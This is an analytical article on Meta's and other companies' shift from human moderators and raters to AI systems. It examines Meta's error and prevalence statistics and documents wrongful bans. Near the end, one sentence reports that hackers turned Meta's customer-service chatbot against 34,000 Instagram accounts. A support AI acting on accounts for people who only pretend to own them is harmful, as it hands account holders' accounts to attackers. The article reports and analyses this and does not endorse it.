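These figures are limited as evidence about automation. Lockdowns changed what people posted and how long they spent online. YouTube had deliberately accepted more wrongful removals, so its numbers reflect that choice as well as the quality of its software. Facebook's self-injury removals had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million before the first full quarter without most reviewers, so something else also lowered them. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists later revisions to some of the 2020 numbers, including a count of self-injury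 removals. The software used in 2020 also could not read the guideline as a language model can.

### Meta's change in 2026

The second large reduction was deliberate. In December 2025 Meta wrote that newer models would let it use less human review in areas that were easy to automate. In March 2026 it announced that it would move enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years and use fewer outside vendors (Meta, 2026). It would deploy each system only after that system consistently performed better than current methods.

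According to the announcement and an accompanying page, people still write the policies and make the most complex and high-impact decisions. They also design, train and evaluate the AI systems, and keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to the police. Software takes on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

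The Oversight Board's co-chairs cautiously welcomed this. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues list possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that companies have neglected. They also ask for independent oversight, regular audits of actual performance, and publication of Meta's test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

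In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, including some on its integrity teams, which work on harmful content and abuse. Reuters later reported that the company had spent the first half of the year exploring much deeper cuts of up to 60% in many teams. Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the AI agents did not perform as expected, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The plan covered work across the company, not just moderation.

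By June, language models had replaced about half of human review requests, and Meta aimed to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of this shift to 2025, so much of it would have come before the March announcement. This article and heise online's both summarise a Financial Times report in which insiders complained that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that saving money was the motive.

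In July the New York Times reported on people who had lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. More than 60,000 users had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new models. But banned users can't find out which tool made the decision, so outsiders can hardly collect cases that would test the new models.

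In November employees told the Guardian that they were working in "skeleton teams" and that the AI struggled with nuance and removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. Accounts of the Guardian's report differ on the size of the cuts. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), some groups had shrunk by half or two-thirds, leaving some with only a third of their staff. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) says that some teams still had half or two-thirds of their former staff.

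The same report cited counts by Repro Uncensored, which also documents bans in Europe. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. This fits the employees' account, but the group can count only the cases it learns about, and more people may have heard of it by 2026. Several countries also had major political events, which bring more contentious posts and more mass reporting.

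### Thirteen per cent fewer than whom?

In both July and November, Meta answered its critics by saying that its newer AI systems, on average, make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 by mistake. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. About 92% of its removals would be right, compared with 90% for the reviewers. The gain is modest but worthwhile on a platform of Meta's size.

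In its public statements of the 13% figure, Meta doesn't explain how it decided which decisions were mistakes. The best clue is that Meta compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If those experts supplied the correct answers, the "humans" in the comparison were presumably ordinary reviewers, and the AI agreed with the experts more often than the ordinary reviewers did. That would support replacing ordinary reviewers but, as with Pinterest's golden set, could not show that the AI is better than the experts.

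Meta could also have used decisions on appeal as the standard. The models learned partly from such decisions, so they could repeat appeal reviewers' habitual mistakes and be scored as correct. The 13% would then partly measure how well the models had learned the habits of Meta's staff.

The result also depends on how the human reviewers worked. A reviewer with a strict quota makes mistakes that the same person would avoid with two more minutes per post. The test may show that AI beats hurried reviewers, which is the relevant comparison for a company that would otherwise pay for them, but it doesn't show that AI beats a smaller team with more time.

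An average can also conceal the problem that employees describe. In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall.

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Other languages | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

An employee who works on Turkish or Portuguese posts could be right that decisions have got much worse, even if Meta is right about the average. That average may also cover only systems that passed Meta's tests, in which case it was bound to favour the AI. Results for each language and policy, with a description of the reference labels, would resolve much of this uncertainty. The Board's co-chairs asked for something similar in March.

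### When AI removes posts and counts what is left

The disruption in 2020 left Facebook's report without a figure for the prevalence of violent content, and readers could see that it was missing. With AI labelling, a company with few reviewers can still publish a figure, and readers can't tell from it whether people or AI did the labelling.

In the 2026 report, Meta credited language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook. Meta had announced in March that the report would be the first to use AI-assisted measurement, so AI may have both removed the posts and helped count the ones that remained.

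The danger is that a model removes the violations it detects, so those that remain are increasingly of kinds it misses. If the model that measures prevalence makes similar mistakes, as AI raters often do, it will miss them too. The table shows nudity per million views. The first two totals match the middle of Meta's published ranges for Facebook, but the last row and the split between plain and disguised nudity are invented.

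| | Plain | Disguised | What careful reviewers would count | What the model would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before better enforcement | 800 | 250 | 1,050 | 800 |
| After better enforcement | 500 | 250 | 750 | 500 |
| After users learn to disguise posts | 400 | 500 | 900 | 400 |

A company that relied on the model throughout would report that nudity had halved. Careful reviewers would have found a drop of only 14%, with a rise between the second and third periods. A company that switched from human to AI labels after the first period would report a 52% drop in the second, when the real drop was 29%.

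An outsider can't tell whether anything like this happened at Meta, but the published figures offer some evidence. A labeller that missed more violations of every kind would have lowered measured prevalence in every category. Instead, Meta reported that most categories were stable and that violent and graphic content rose on both platforms, from 0.15–0.16% of views to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. A change in how Meta labels nudity would probably have affected both platforms, but nudity on Instagram was not among the exceptions. This makes Meta's explanation somewhat more believable, though it does not rule out a labelling change confined to nudity on Facebook.

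In its two reports of 2026, Meta credited both falls in prevalence to its own technology, one to adjusted detection tools and the other to language models. But it attributed the rises to better reviewer training for nudity on Instagram and to real-world events for violent content. All four explanations may be correct, but readers of the reports can't check any of them, because a change in labelling and a change in content can produce the same number.

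Meta could separate the two by running its new measuring process on stored samples from late 2025. If the new process again gave 0.10–0.11% for nudity on Facebook, a switch in labellers could not explain the later drop. The test would not cover ways of disguising content that users invented afterwards, so people would still have to label some recent posts without seeing the model's answers.

Outside audits have not filled this gap. In 2019 an advisory group reviewed whether Facebook's metrics were accurate and meaningful, but *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) notes that Facebook did not set the group up to audit the labelling of data. In 2022 the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the company's figures for the last quarter of 2021. Its opinion, published in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), covered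 controls and calculations but expressly excluded whether Meta had labelled content correctly. An auditor can confirm that 20 violating views in 10,000 make 0.20% without knowing whether 20 is the correct count.

The human review behind the figures may also have become less strict before AI took part in it. In an unaudited appendix to the 2022 document, Meta wrote that at least two people reviewed every sample. By March 2025, it wrote only that it "may" have two people review a sample, though this could just be more cautious wording.

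### Meta's precision figures

Meta's other main measure is precision, which it reported as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram.

On Instagram, the share of removals that were mistakes fell from nearly 13% to about 8%. Better models may explain the drop, but so may higher confidence thresholds like those Meta announced in January 2025, which also let more violations through.

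Overall precision depends mostly on the largest categories. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company calculates mistakes separately for each kind of harm before adding them up, because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 10 million posts for violence and incitement with 60% precision. Overall precision would still be 91%, even though four in ten removals for violence and incitement were mistakes.

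Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of everything people post, which gives a much smaller percentage. In the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items on its platforms. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million items in those three months.

As of December 2025, people labelled the samples used to measure precision, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta's March statement about AI measurement mentions only prevalence, so the precision figures may still be based on human labels. If AI labelled those samples too, a wrongful removal would raise measured precision when the labelling model agreed with the model that removed the content.

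A fault in shared software can also affect every user at once, rather than just the one queue a careless reviewer handles. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. A company can usually fix software faster than it can correct a reviewer, if someone notices the fault.

### Layoffs at TikTok, Google's contractor and xAI

TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to Elton. The company points to its 97% rate of automated removals, but that figure doesn't measure how many removals are correct or how many harmful videos the software misses. The London moderators' work may have mattered most for catching those missed videos.

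Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated and improved the answers of Google's AI products, including its Gemini chatbot. Workers said the company was using their ratings to train a system that could rate answers automatically. Some had also been campaigning over pay and conditions, and two filed complaints with the US labour board alleging unfair dismissal, so automation may not be the only reason for the layoffs.

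Business Insider reported that month that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off at least 500 people, about a third of its data annotation team. They were general "AI tutors", who label data and rate answers for the Grok chatbot. At the same time, xAI announced that it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science and medicine. The company was changing who rated answers as much as it was cutting raters. Doctors are better at checking medical answers, but a general group may be better at noticing when an answer would confuse or offend an ordinary user.

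The effects of these two layoffs are harder to trace than the effects at YouTube in 2020. Platforms publish quarterly counts of removals, appeals and reinstatements, but there is no comparable count of wrong ratings in AI training. If Grok or Gemini gave worse answers six months later, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was the loss of raters or some other change to the model.

### Which checks became weaker

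Some of the lost checks appear in companies' own documents or in accounts from employees and users. The loss of others is a reasonable guess about what happens when fewer people do the work.

| Check | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | Meta uses AI to help measure prevalence | That the measurement misses the same violations as enforcement |
| Staff who notice and object | Employees describe smaller and disbanded teams | That more mistakes now go unnoticed |
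| Local knowledge | Employees report more errors outside English | That the staff cuts caused those errors |
| A person to contact | Users and employees describe failed attempts to reach one | How many users this affects |

The second row matters because companies have found many mistakes without waiting for users to appeal. In the last quarter of 2021, users appealed only about 200 of Facebook's actions against posts on suicide and self-injury, but the company restored 95,300 such posts. Software may have restored many of these posts in bulk, though someone probably had to discover the fault first. One Meta employee told the Guardian about repeatedly trying to raise an issue with other teams and finding that those teams no longer existed. In 2025, Meta also began using AI for much of its risk review of new features, according to heise online, so fewer people may get the chance to object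 before a feature launches.

Employees can still object by talking to reporters, as several did in 2026. But they do so after the harm is done, and outsiders can't easily check what they say.

Local knowledge was scarce before the cuts. According to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala during the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka, although much of the incitement was in that language. The riots reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, uses such cases to warn against the 2026 cuts, but this one can also support the opposite conclusion. A model that reads Sinhala reasonably well could check far more posts than two people, and Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about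 80 languages. An automated system may lack people in the country who can warn that a rumour is spreading and that a familiar word has become a call to attack. Facebook barely had such people in 2018 either, and local groups complained that it had largely ignored their reports.

The clearest evidence that users have lost a person to contact comes from individual cases. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for fraud in March 2026. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin describes the rejection as automated. That would seem inconsistent with Meta's promise, made the same month, that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts, although the promise does not mean that a person decides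 every appeal.

Meta now offers an AI support assistant that typically responds in under five seconds, and most users who gave feedback reported a good experience. It may well be better than a help page for someone who has forgotten a password. But in May hackers used the company's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A support system that can act on accounts therefore also needs protection from people who pretend to own them. Another Meta employee told the Guardian that even users who knew someone at the company now found it very difficult to reach anyone who could help.

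Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened. If the hackers posted the material, a model that looked only at the posts could have rated them all correctly and still banned the wrong person.
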